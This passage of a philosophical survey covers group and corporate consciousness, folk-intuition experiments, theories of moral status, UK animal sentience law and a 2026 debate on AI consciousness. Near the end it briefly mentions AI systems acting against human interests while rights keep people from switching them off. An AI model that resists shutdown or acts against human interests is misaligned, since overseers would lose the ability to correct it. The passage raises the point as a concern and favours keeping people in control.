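List looks for a *bridge principle*, a rule that connects a system's workings to its experiences. It should count people, chimpanzees and dogs as conscious and tables and combustion engines as not conscious, and it should do so for a reason. He finds fault with most of the candidates:

- If every agent has experiences, companies have them, but so do simple robots.
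- If experience requires representing one's own mental states, a company could qualify by monitoring its own decisions, but most animals would probably not.
- If experience requires a living brain, companies have none, but the rule doesn't explain why a brain is conscious when its owner is awake and not in a coma. Adding that the neurons must fire in synchrony doesn't help, because they also do so in seizures that take consciousness away.
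- If experience requires a global workspace, a company could have one in the form of a central exchange that gathers information and sends it round the departments. But List shares Chalmers's doubt that the theory explains more than access.

He settles on integrated information theory, which he thinks promising though unproven, because it gives a measure that applies to brains and companies alike. He uses a simplified version of phi, taken from Aaronson. Imagine a system of switches, each on or off, with a rule that determines every switch's next state from the present state of the system. Cut the system into two parts, A and B. Keep A's present state fixed, set B's switches at random, and work out how uncertain A's next state becomes, in bits. This quantity, EI(B→A), measures how much A depends on B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

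EI(B→A) + EI(A→B)

Phi is this sum for the cut across which the parts depend on each other least, after adjusting for the parts' sizes. Two switches have only one possible cut. If each switch reverses its own state, randomising one makes no difference to the other, and phi is 0. If each copies the other, randomising either one leaves the other's next state completely uncertain. That is one bit in each direction, so phi is 2.

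List thinks any cut through a person's cortex would separate parts that depend heavily on one another, but that a company is easy to cut. Its departments mostly run themselves, and its board would still function fairly well if some members were replaced at random. Most of the company's information processing also happens inside individual heads, a point Chalmers had suggested to Schwitzgebel. List therefore expects a company's phi to be above zero but far below that of a rat or a mouse. Tononi's rule that only the most integrated level is conscious would also exclude companies, but List's argument does not need it. His argument requires only that nothing has much experience without a high phi, not that everything with a high phi is conscious.

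Kramer answers that this describes large bureaucracies better than it describes other groups. Soldiers in a platoon constantly tell one another where the enemy is and what supplies remain. If a random process replaced one player in a tennis doubles pair, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples divide up what they remember, so each relies on the other for part of it. Kramer suggests that groups like these might be conscious while they work on a shared task. A platoon, as a single subject, might hear a loud noise even if some of its soldiers heard nothing.

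The tennis example exposes a weakness in the argument about the board. A board can go on functioning while its members' states depend heavily on what the others say, and phi measures that dependence. But Kramer shows only that members of some groups affect one another, which List never denied. The amount of information that passes between two tennis players is presumably tiny compared with what passes between the halves of either player's brain. Kramer also counts only the information that matters to the group's task, whereas phi in List's version covers every physical state of the system, whether or not it matters to the task.

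The larger uncertainty is whether experience requires a high phi at all. List cites the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but seems to produce no experience, perhaps because its parts interact less. He also cites the complexity index, which falls in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. This is evidence that integration matters in human brains, but it does not establish a law that applies to companies. Nobody has calculated phi for a company, so List's comparison with a mouse is an educated guess. Someone who rejects the theory but accepts Clark's requirement of close synchrony could still use much of the same reasoning.

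### Pettit's milder group consciousness

In a 2018 article, "Consciousness Incorporated", Pettit describes a kind of group consciousness that he hopes will interest philosophers without being too mysterious. On his view, a group is nothing more than its members, suitably organised, just as a statue is nothing more than its molecules in a certain arrangement. Schwitzgebel found it hard to tell how much Pettit was claiming, and distinguished three things that "group consciousness" might mean.

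The weakest claim is that many people have the same kind of experience at once. When an actor collapses on stage and the audience is alarmed, each person in it feels alarm, and nothing else does. The strongest claim is that the group has its own stream of experience in addition to its members' streams, so a group of three people contains four streams. Schwitzgebel argued for this claim in the case of the United States.

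Pettit seems to want something in between. The group in his example believes three claims, though no member believes all three. Schwitzgebel asks what makes this a *conscious* belief of the group. If it is conscious because members consciously accept the separate claims, or consciously accept that "we" believe them all, then only the members have experiences, and Pettit has added a rule for attributing some of those experiences to the group. If it is conscious because the connections between members produce a further experience, Pettit holds the strong view after all.

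It is hard to see a stable position between these two. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Luke Roelofs proposed one in which the group does have an experience, made up entirely of its members' experiences in certain relations. But if this means that there is something it is like to be the group, it is about as surprising as the strong view, whatever the experience is made of. Pettit says he is setting phenomenal consciousness aside, and he cites List's criticism of Schwitzgebel with approval, so the most natural reading is that he means access consciousness.

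### Imagining what a group feels

A quicker way to reject group experience is to ask whether a company could have a headache. The philosopher Georg Theiner thinks groups can engage in cognition, but that it seems implausible by this "headache criterion" that they have minds. Bryce Huebner replies, in a passage List quotes, that it is "just as hard to imagine" how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious.

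Huebner is right that our failure to imagine group experience doesn't prove that groups lack it. We also can't imagine how a brain has experiences, yet brains have them. But this comparison doesn't support group experience, because each of us knows from our own case that at least one mass of neurons is conscious, and nobody has comparable evidence about a company. It means only that the case against group experience has to rest on arguments such as List's.

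### Experiments on ordinary intuitions

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz investigated whether people without philosophical training also feel that companies cannot have experiences. According to Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, they found that English speakers often write that Microsoft "intends" or "decides" something, but not that it feels happy or is in pain. They then asked people to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6, while five about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, had average ratings between 2.1 and 4.7.

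Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and will not apply it to companies. They did not think people were just looking for a resemblance to human bodies, because people were fairly willing to say that a chair given a mind by a sorceress could feel happy or sad. The average rating was 5.6 for the chair and 1.8 for Acme.

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, proposed a simpler explanation. Joy usually goes with smiling and laughing, and a company can't do either. They asked 22 students to rate sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. Another 51 students rated the original sentences, and their ratings showed the same gap between beliefs and experiences, about as large as the gap between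 the two kinds of behaviour. People might refuse to attribute joy to Acme because of what companies can do, without considering whether there is something it is like to be one.

This does not explain another of Knobe and Prinz's results. People thought it natural to say that Acme "regrets its recent decision" but odd to say that it "is feeling regret". Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence says what the regret is about, so they tested the opposite combination. In the table, the top and bottom rows come from Knobe and Prinz, and the middle two from Sytsma and Machery.

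| Wording | Regret | Upset |
|---|---|---|
| Says what it is about, without "feeling" | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Says what it is about, with "feeling" | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Does not say, without "feeling" | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Does not say, with "feeling" | 2.8 | 1.9 |

In the new study, sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher than those without, though neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. The two studies used different groups of people, so comparing their figures gives only weak evidence that "feeling" lowers ratings when the rest of the sentence stays the same. Adam Arico tested all four combinations in one study, using McDonald's and a man called Donald. According to Reuter, "feeling" made no difference, but saying what the company was upset about made a large one. People found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset, mostly when the sentence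 gave no such context.

Sytsma and Machery also told 48 people about a stockbroker who defines depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes, and who says this is happening at Acme. "Acme Corporation is depressed" received an average rating of 4.1, and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" received 4.0. So the original finding that companies' feelings sound odder than their intentions holds up fairly well, but Knobe and Prinz's explanation for it does not.

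When people attribute mental states to a company, they may not be talking about it as a single thing. In a study by Phelan, Arico and Nichols, people who had to replace a group's name with a pronoun tended to choose a plural one when the sentence attributed a mental state, whether a belief or a feeling. "Microsoft intends" may just mean that the people who run Microsoft intend. This is a problem for anyone who cites ordinary language as support for group agents.

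Huebner and two colleagues repeated Knobe and Prinz's comparison with students in the United States and Hong Kong. Students in both places were less willing to attribute experiences to companies than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong.

If ratings depend on wording and on where people live, they are poor evidence about what companies feel. Stable ratings would not be much better, because respondents have no way to check what a company feels. They may not be considering the philosophers' question either. Reuter reports another experiment by Sytsma and Machery, in which people without philosophical training tended to say that a simple robot saw red (5.15 out of 7) but did not feel pain (2.54). People with a philosophical background were more doubtful that it saw red (3.48). The untrained group may have meant only that the robot could tell red from other colours. Intuitions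 are more relevant if Papineau is right that our use of "conscious" partly determines what the word refers to. Even then, they would show how people apply the word to companies, which would not much help someone wondering whether a company suffers.

### Ant colonies

An ant colony is a good comparison for a company because the ants do not understand what the colony is doing. Some small ants that live in rock crevices have to find a new home when the old one breaks. Scouts inspect possible sites, and a scout that finds a good one leads a nestmate there. The better the site, the sooner the scout starts. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. The colony can choose the better of two sites even if most scouts have visited only one.

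Such a colony is plausibly an agent by List's definition. The number of ants at each site represents how good the site is, and the whole colony acts on these numbers. The colony has access to this information in a limited sense, since the information controls what it does, but it does not reason from the information in other ways or report it. Most theories of consciousness were made for brains, so one has to extend them beyond brains to say whether the colony has experiences.

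| Theory | Would the colony be conscious? |
|---|---|
| Experience comes with any goal-directed agency | Yes. |
| Global workspace theory | Only on a loose reading. News of the winning site comes to move the whole colony, but it spreads from ant to ant, without a central exchange. |
| Higher-order theory | Probably not. Scouts respond to how many ants have reached a site, but nothing represents the colony as seeing or preferring it. |
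| Integrated information theory | Not if a single ant's brain integrates more than the colony does, because of Tononi's exclusion rule. Without that rule, it might be conscious to a very small degree. |
| Experience requires nerve tissue, or recurrent activity in sensory areas | No, although each ant might be. |

A company meets the standards of access and self-monitoring better than a colony does. But the objection that a group's intelligence belongs to its members counts against companies and countries, not against the colony. No ant has compared the sites for the colony, and Kammerer's anti-nesting rule does not apply, because no ant needs to think about the colony. If group experience required intelligence that the members lack, colonies would be better candidates than companies.

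That would not make groups good candidates for having experiences. The immune system also recognises threats, remembers them for decades and coordinates billions of cells, none of which has information about the whole system, yet hardly anyone suspects that it has experiences. Someone who thinks an ant colony feels something when it chooses a nest would have to explain what the colony has that the immune system lacks.

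## Brain criteria, philosophical criteria and moral status

People want to know whether rabbits, lobsters or unresponsive patients have experiences largely because the answer seems to affect how we should treat them. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth expect progress in the field to inform debates about animal welfare and about the beginning and end of life. But an experiment could show at most that a rabbit feels pain. To conclude that hurting it is wrong, we also need a moral premise.

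A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a cup may wrong its owner, but not the cup. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers says a being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial moral status if it matters to any extent. Most people would give a rabbit partial moral status.

### From a finding to a duty

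Suppose researchers find that an injured rabbit guards its wound, that signals from the wound reach its cortex, and that a painkiller weakens the signals and stops the guarding. Someone could then argue as follows.

1. The rabbit's brain and behaviour respond to injury in these ways.
2. An animal whose brain and behaviour respond in these ways feels pain.
3. So the rabbit feels pain.
4. Any being that can feel pain has moral status.
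5. So the rabbit has moral status.

An experiment could establish the first premise. The second links the finding to a mental capacity, and no experiment shows that link directly, even for people. As Love points out, no biological marker can prove or disprove that another person is in pain, so what the person says remains the best evidence. Complicated behaviour does not guarantee experience either. Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, mention Ken Parks, who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres through the suburbs of Ontario and stabbed his parents-in-law, apparently without being conscious. They admit that there is little direct evidence that people in his state have no experiences.

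The fourth premise links the capacity to moral status, and no amount of brain research could confirm it. Two vets could agree on every fact about the rabbit's nerves and on how much pain it feels, and still disagree about whether that pain is a reason not to test shampoo on it.

This premise is easy to overlook because hardly anyone doubts that pain matters. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer criticizes people for treating sentience as a "black box", assuming that it determines who matters without knowing much about what it is or how it could do this. This turns the moral question "Who has rights?" into the seemingly factual question "Who is sentient?" Kammerer thinks many people have treated the will of God in the same way, agreeing that they had to obey it while disagreeing about what it was.

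### Vulcans

On the *sentience view*, a being has moral status if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question is "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer argued in 1975 that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. The view fits Kammerer's observation that, in surgery, we worry a great deal about pain a patient might feel and very little about similar brain activity in a patient who feels nothing.

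Chalmers agrees that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status but denies that it is necessary. He imagines *Vulcans*, a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act consciously, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. They still have projects, such as advancing science or helping those around them, because they judge them important. Chalmers knows of no real person like this. The closest may be Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

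Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. To support this judgement, he imagines people whose pleasures and pains are very faint. If these people matter as much as anyone, it would be odd if Vulcans, who differ from them only slightly, did not matter at all. But if these people matter much less, real people with a narrow emotional range would matter less than excitable ones, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

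A similar argument can be made against Chalmers's own view. A being with only the faintest experience seems to differ very little from one with none, yet he is inclined to think that only the first matters morally. He could answer that the step from no experience to some is never small. That answer is weaker if Schwitzgebel is right that consciousness has borderline cases.

Defenders of the sentience view can also deny that Vulcans want anything. Some philosophers think that desiring something partly consists in feeling pleasure at getting it or at the prospect of getting it. Chalmers replies that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", arguing that separate brain systems produce them and that each can occur without the other. This research matters because Vulcans with projects would be impossible if motivation always needed pleasure. But it doesn't show that a creature that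 had never liked anything could still want things.

Smithies defends the sentience view in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He borrows the example of Radioman, who has an urge to turn on every radio he finds but no interest in hearing anything. Smithies thinks this urge gives Radioman no good reason to turn them on, and that a Vulcan, who has no feelings, would have no good reasons to act either. Chalmers answers that Vulcans, unlike Radioman, act because they judge something is worth doing. Smithies also imagines a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is an occasional sense of brightness. He thinks the blob clearly has no moral status, because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He tentatively suggests that any experience gives a being partial moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full moral status.

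The Vulcans and the blob both have experiences without good or bad feelings, but only the Vulcans care how things turn out. Anyone who wants to spare the Vulcans but isn't troubled about the blob seems to be responding to this difference. The philosopher Luke Roelofs similarly proposed that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. To test whether the states have to be *conscious*, we need to consider a being with goals but no experience.

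### Goals without experience

Chalmers uses zombies for this purpose. A runaway trolley will hit either one conscious person or five zombies, and you can choose which. He is fairly confident that you should save the person. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, he no longer has a clear intuition, but in practice he would save the zombies, reasoning that if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it is reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

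Smithies agrees that zombies have no moral status, but thinks Chalmers can't explain why without excluding Vulcans too. If zombies don't matter because nothing feels good or bad to them, then Vulcans don't matter either, for the same reason. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) argues that Vulcans are a reason to think all conscious beings matter, but that trying to explain why may lead to the view that consciousness isn't necessary for moral status.

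Chalmers suggests that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only *to* a conscious being. Lee's *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) develops a theory of this kind, on which consciousness is what allows a life to go well or badly for the one who lives it. But if "meaningful to a being" just means "experienced by that being as meaningful", Chalmers's explanation repeats the claim it was meant to support.

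Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that many defences of the moral importance of experience beg the question in this way. He takes seriously the view that moral status depends on what a mind can do, partly because experience can't explain why beings that all have it seem to differ in status. He is right that if people matter more than rabbits, the explanation must involve more than whether they have experiences. But it could still be true that neither would matter without any. Levy also argues that experience doesn't matter because it makes no difference. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (2019), a reply to his earlier work, points out that a critic can instead start from the conviction that experience matters and infer that it must make a difference.

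In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen argues that a being with no capacity for consciousness could benefit from getting what it wants, but only under much stricter conditions than some arguments for this view imply.

### Pain and the right to life

Levy and Savulescu ask what difference consciousness would make to the care of an unresponsive patient, such as the woman who imagined playing tennis in Owen's scanner. They think the decision whether to stop feeding such a patient depends on much more than whether the patient is conscious. Families and doctors sometimes disagree about this decision, but both sides tend to assume that it depends on consciousness alone.

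If the patient has experiences, her welfare counts, and doctors have a reason to give her painkillers and perhaps sedatives or antidepressants. But Levy and Savulescu think an interest in *continuing to live* requires a sophisticated form of access consciousness. The patient would have to be able to think of herself as someone with a past and a future, make plans, and have preferences about how her life goes. Following an instruction for 30 seconds doesn't show that she can do any of this. If she can't, and has no good prospect of recovery, they see little reason to keep her alive.

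They reach a similar conclusion about most animals, although great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions. We need a good justification to hurt a rabbit but very little to kill it painlessly. A being that meets the higher standard has a right to life that no number of trivial interests can outweigh, though important enough interests can.

Levy and Savulescu are right that the same finding can support one duty and not another. Their standard for the right to life is harder to accept, since newborn babies don't meet it. It also assumes that death harms only those who care about their future. One could hold that death harms a rabbit by depriving it of good experiences, whether or not it could look forward to them. Levy and Savulescu acknowledge that a patient might have plans and hopes but be unable to communicate them, so a failed test would be weak evidence against a right to life.

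### Kammerer's case against relying on experience

Kammerer thinks ethics should not depend on experience at all. He assumes materialism, which he thinks leaves two options. If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, as illusionists believe, it cannot give anyone moral status. If it does exist, it is a physical process that introspection misrepresents, and Kammerer gives two arguments against basing moral status on it.

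One argument starts from the view, which Kammerer shares with Papineau and Carruthers, that in some cases there is no fact about whether an animal has experiences. People would then have to decide whether to call it "conscious", but, the argument goes, whether an animal matters morally shouldn't depend on an arbitrary decision about a word.

The other argument concerns how we know that pain is bad. Moral impressions can be mistaken. For example, most ancient Greeks seem to have seen nothing intrinsically wrong with slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very wrong. Our knowledge that pain is bad seems more secure, because we need only attend to our own pain to have it. But if introspection misrepresents what pain is, we can be less sure that it is accurate about pain's value. Kammerer adds that this problem would remain even if scientists found a single brain process behind every experience,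 because we would still have to ask why *that process* should matter.

The first argument assumes that moral status is always determinate, which Kammerer admits he hasn't fully defended. It also affects only unclear cases. If rabbits are conscious on every reasonable reading of "conscious", nobody has to make an arbitrary decision about them. The second argument is more troubling, but introspection could be wrong about the nature of pain and still right that pain is bad. People who thought lightning was a weapon of the gods were still right to fear it. Kammerer would answer that they could see what lightning did to trees, whereas only introspection seems to reveal that pain is bad in itself. This difference is a reason to be less certain that pain is bad, but it doesn't make that belief more doubtful than other moral beliefs.

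Kammerer would base animal ethics on desires. On his view, pain is bad because an animal in pain usually wants it to stop, and this desire goes unsatisfied. He thinks "desire" is easier to study than "experience" because we can define it by what it does. He also warns against looking for a new all-or-nothing line. On some views, even a bacterium can value some states of its surroundings over others. At the other extreme, a person can want a thing to flourish and also want to keep wanting that.

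Desires probably do not avoid the problem of indeterminacy. Whether a bacterium that swims towards sugar *wants* it depends on which definition of "want" we choose. Kammerer can say that desires come in degrees and that the higher ones matter more, but a defender of the sentience view can say the same about experience. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer defends his arguments against Leonard Dung, who thinks that sentience keeps its moral importance.

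Carruthers expects animal ethics to remain largely unchanged, but Kammerer disagrees. We cared about a rabbit's pain partly because we knew from our own case how bad pain is, and he thinks we can't keep the conclusion if we give up the evidence for it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests another option for eliminativists, valuing physical processes directly. We could find out which brain processes lead people to say they are suffering, then look for similar processes in animals and machines. This might also reveal processes in our own brains that matter although we can't report them. The proposal makes the moral premise explicit, since someone has to decide which processes to value. But a rabbit's processes will resemble ours only in some respects, and deciding which similarities count is as hard as deciding whether the rabbit is conscious.

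### Eight criteria in British law

Governments have to act before philosophers agree. In 2021, while preparing a law on animal sentience, the British government commissioned a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) drew on over 300 studies and used eight criteria for sentience.

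| Criterion | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. | Neural |
| It has brain regions that combine information from different senses. | Neural |
| Nerve pathways connect the receptors to these regions. | Neural |
| Painkillers, anaesthetics or its own brain chemicals change how it responds to harm. | Neural and behavioural |
| It weighs avoiding harm against getting a reward. | Behavioural |
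| It protects or tends an injured part of its body in flexible ways. | Behavioural |
| It learns that something predicts harm, or learns new ways to avoid harm. | Behavioural |
| When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic. | Behavioural |

No single criterion shows that an animal feels pain. For example, eyeblink conditioning seems to meet the seventh criterion, but rabbits can learn simple associations without most of their forebrain. The review therefore looked at how many criteria each group of animals met and how good the evidence was for each. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, which uses the same framework, reports high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five criteria, and high confidence that lobsters and crayfish meet three. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* reports that squid meet five and nautiluses one.

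These scores partly reflect how much scientists have studied each animal. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* explains that the reviewers found no clear evidence of any group failing a criterion. Scientists had long studied octopuses and true crabs but had barely studied shrimps. Birch and colleagues therefore recommended treating all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient, not just the well-studied ones.

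LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government accepted the recommendation, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in 2022. A notice of the review under the same title quotes the minister, Lord Goldsmith, as saying that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain" and that it was therefore right for the law to cover them. He overstated the science, since meeting the criteria only makes sentience more probable. His conclusion also depends on a moral premise that biology cannot supply, though most supporters of an animal welfare law would already accept it.

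The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, so rabbits didn't have to pass the eight tests. Legal recognition that an animal matters doesn't settle what people owe it. The Act created a committee that examines whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare, but it doesn't itself ban any way of catching or cooking a lobster.

### Acting under uncertainty

Birch had already argued in 2017 that uncertainty about whether animals are sentient is no excuse for delaying affordable measures to protect them when they may be suffering badly. He proposed protecting a whole order of animals once there is good evidence of one credible sign of sentience in any species within it. Protecting lobsters could prevent a great deal of suffering if they feel pain, at the risk of wasting some money and effort if they don't.

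This reasoning works best when protection requires little sacrifice and the evidence shows more than a bare possibility. If one sign is enough, it matters a great deal which signs are credible, because even Andrews's worm shows some of the markers that researchers use.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo has suggested multiplying the probability that an animal is sentient by how much it would matter if it were. This allows weak evidence to count for a little, but large numbers of animals can then outweigh everything else. Suppose each worm in a flower bed has a 3% chance of feeling pain. A thousand worms would then count as much as 30 that certainly felt pain. If a worm's pain mattered as much as a rabbit's, digging the bed could be worse than injuring a rabbit. To avoid this result, we need a view about how much different animals' pain matters, which the probability of sentience doesn't provide.

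Precaution can also apply to the moral premise that feeling is all that matters. Someone who is sure that a being feels nothing may still doubt this premise, as in Chalmers's choice between the chicken and the zombies.

### Four cases

The three bases for moral status (feeling, sophisticated access and agency) give different results for a rabbit, an unresponsive patient, a nation and an AI system.

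| | Feeling: can things feel good or bad to it? | Access: can it think about itself and its future? | Agency: does it pursue goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Very probably. | Probably not, so Levy and Savulescu would deny it a right to life. | Yes. It seeks food and avoids danger. |
| Unresponsive patient | Probably, if she follows commands in a scanner. Otherwise uncertain. | Possibly, but following commands doesn't show it. | Yes, in a limited way, if she follows commands. |
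| Nation | Probably not, over and above its citizens. | Yes, if it can use its records and plans as a person uses memories and intentions. | Yes, by List's definition. |
| AI system | Disputed. | It can reason about itself and plan, but whether this amounts to a continuing self is unclear. | Many systems pursue goals. Whether they want anything is disputed. |

Nations are a problem for anyone who thinks access or agency is enough for moral status. A nation has a history, makes plans and acts on them, and does better than a rabbit in these respects. Yet when Czechoslovakia peacefully split into two countries at the end of 1992, hardly anyone thought a being with a right to life had died. People who regretted the split could say it was bad for Czechs and Slovaks, or that something valuable had been lost. Levy could answer that a nation's abilities belong mainly to its members, so a nation was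 never a good example of a mind. But anyone who bases moral status on abilities would then need to explain which abilities are a being's own.

### The 2026 dispute about AI

Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI running on silicon is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. Their reasons were that intelligence and consciousness are different, that there is reason to doubt that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and that several theories tie consciousness to what a system is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth makes a longer case that consciousness depends on being alive, though he thinks conscious AI would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

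In *Could AI become conscious?*, Mitchell (2026) agrees that current systems are probably not conscious. But he objects that the first reason has no bearing on future systems, and that the article offers hardly any evidence that metabolism, electromagnetic fields or other biological features are necessary. He adds that consciousness might depend on what a system does even if that isn't a digital computation, a possibility the article leaves out.

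Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, attacks the first reason more directly. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it includes "doing, or performing functions". Under this definition, an AI that monitored the reliability of its own judgements would count only as more intelligent, even though researchers have linked that ability to consciousness in people. Fleming concludes that the argument rules out conscious AI regardless of future experimental results.

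Fleming's complaint resembles Cohen and Dennett's objection to Block, that nobody can test a theory that separates experience from function. He is right that a definition shouldn't settle the matter. But Seth, Block and Tononi could treat functions as evidence of consciousness, but weaker evidence in a machine. A rabbit shares our ancestry, much of our brain and some of our abilities, whereas an AI system shares only abilities. Seth, Block and Tononi also warn that fluent language makes people too quick to see a mind in an AI system. They point out that people aren't tempted to see one in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Fleming accepts this point.

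The article also recommends that researchers not treat AI as conscious by default. According to Gubailovsky (2026), writing in Russian for TechInsider, the article rejects the precautionary case for protecting AI because uncertainty is not complete ignorance, and because seeing consciousness where there is none would also be a mistake. Seth writes in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that if AI systems had rights, people might be unable to turn them off even when the systems acted against human interests. Protecting lobsters carries no comparable risk. The risk of losing control is a good reason to be wary of strong rights for AI, but a weaker reason to oppose modest measures that leave people in control.

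Chalmers thinks AI systems may become able to see and think consciously before they can feel pleasure or pain. If so, the disagreement about Vulcans would have practical consequences. On the sentience view, people could use such systems as tools without wronging them, but on Chalmers's view this could be a moral catastrophe. The disagreement matters much less for animals, because he thinks any conscious animal very probably has feelings.

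Fleming predicts that people may come to accept that AI has everything we associate with human consciousness and still deny it moral status. He suggests that moral status may depend on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to keep themselves alive. This criterion would include the rabbit and the patient but exclude today's AI systems. But plants are also frail and have to keep themselves alive, so Fleming would need to explain why a rabbit matters more than a plant.
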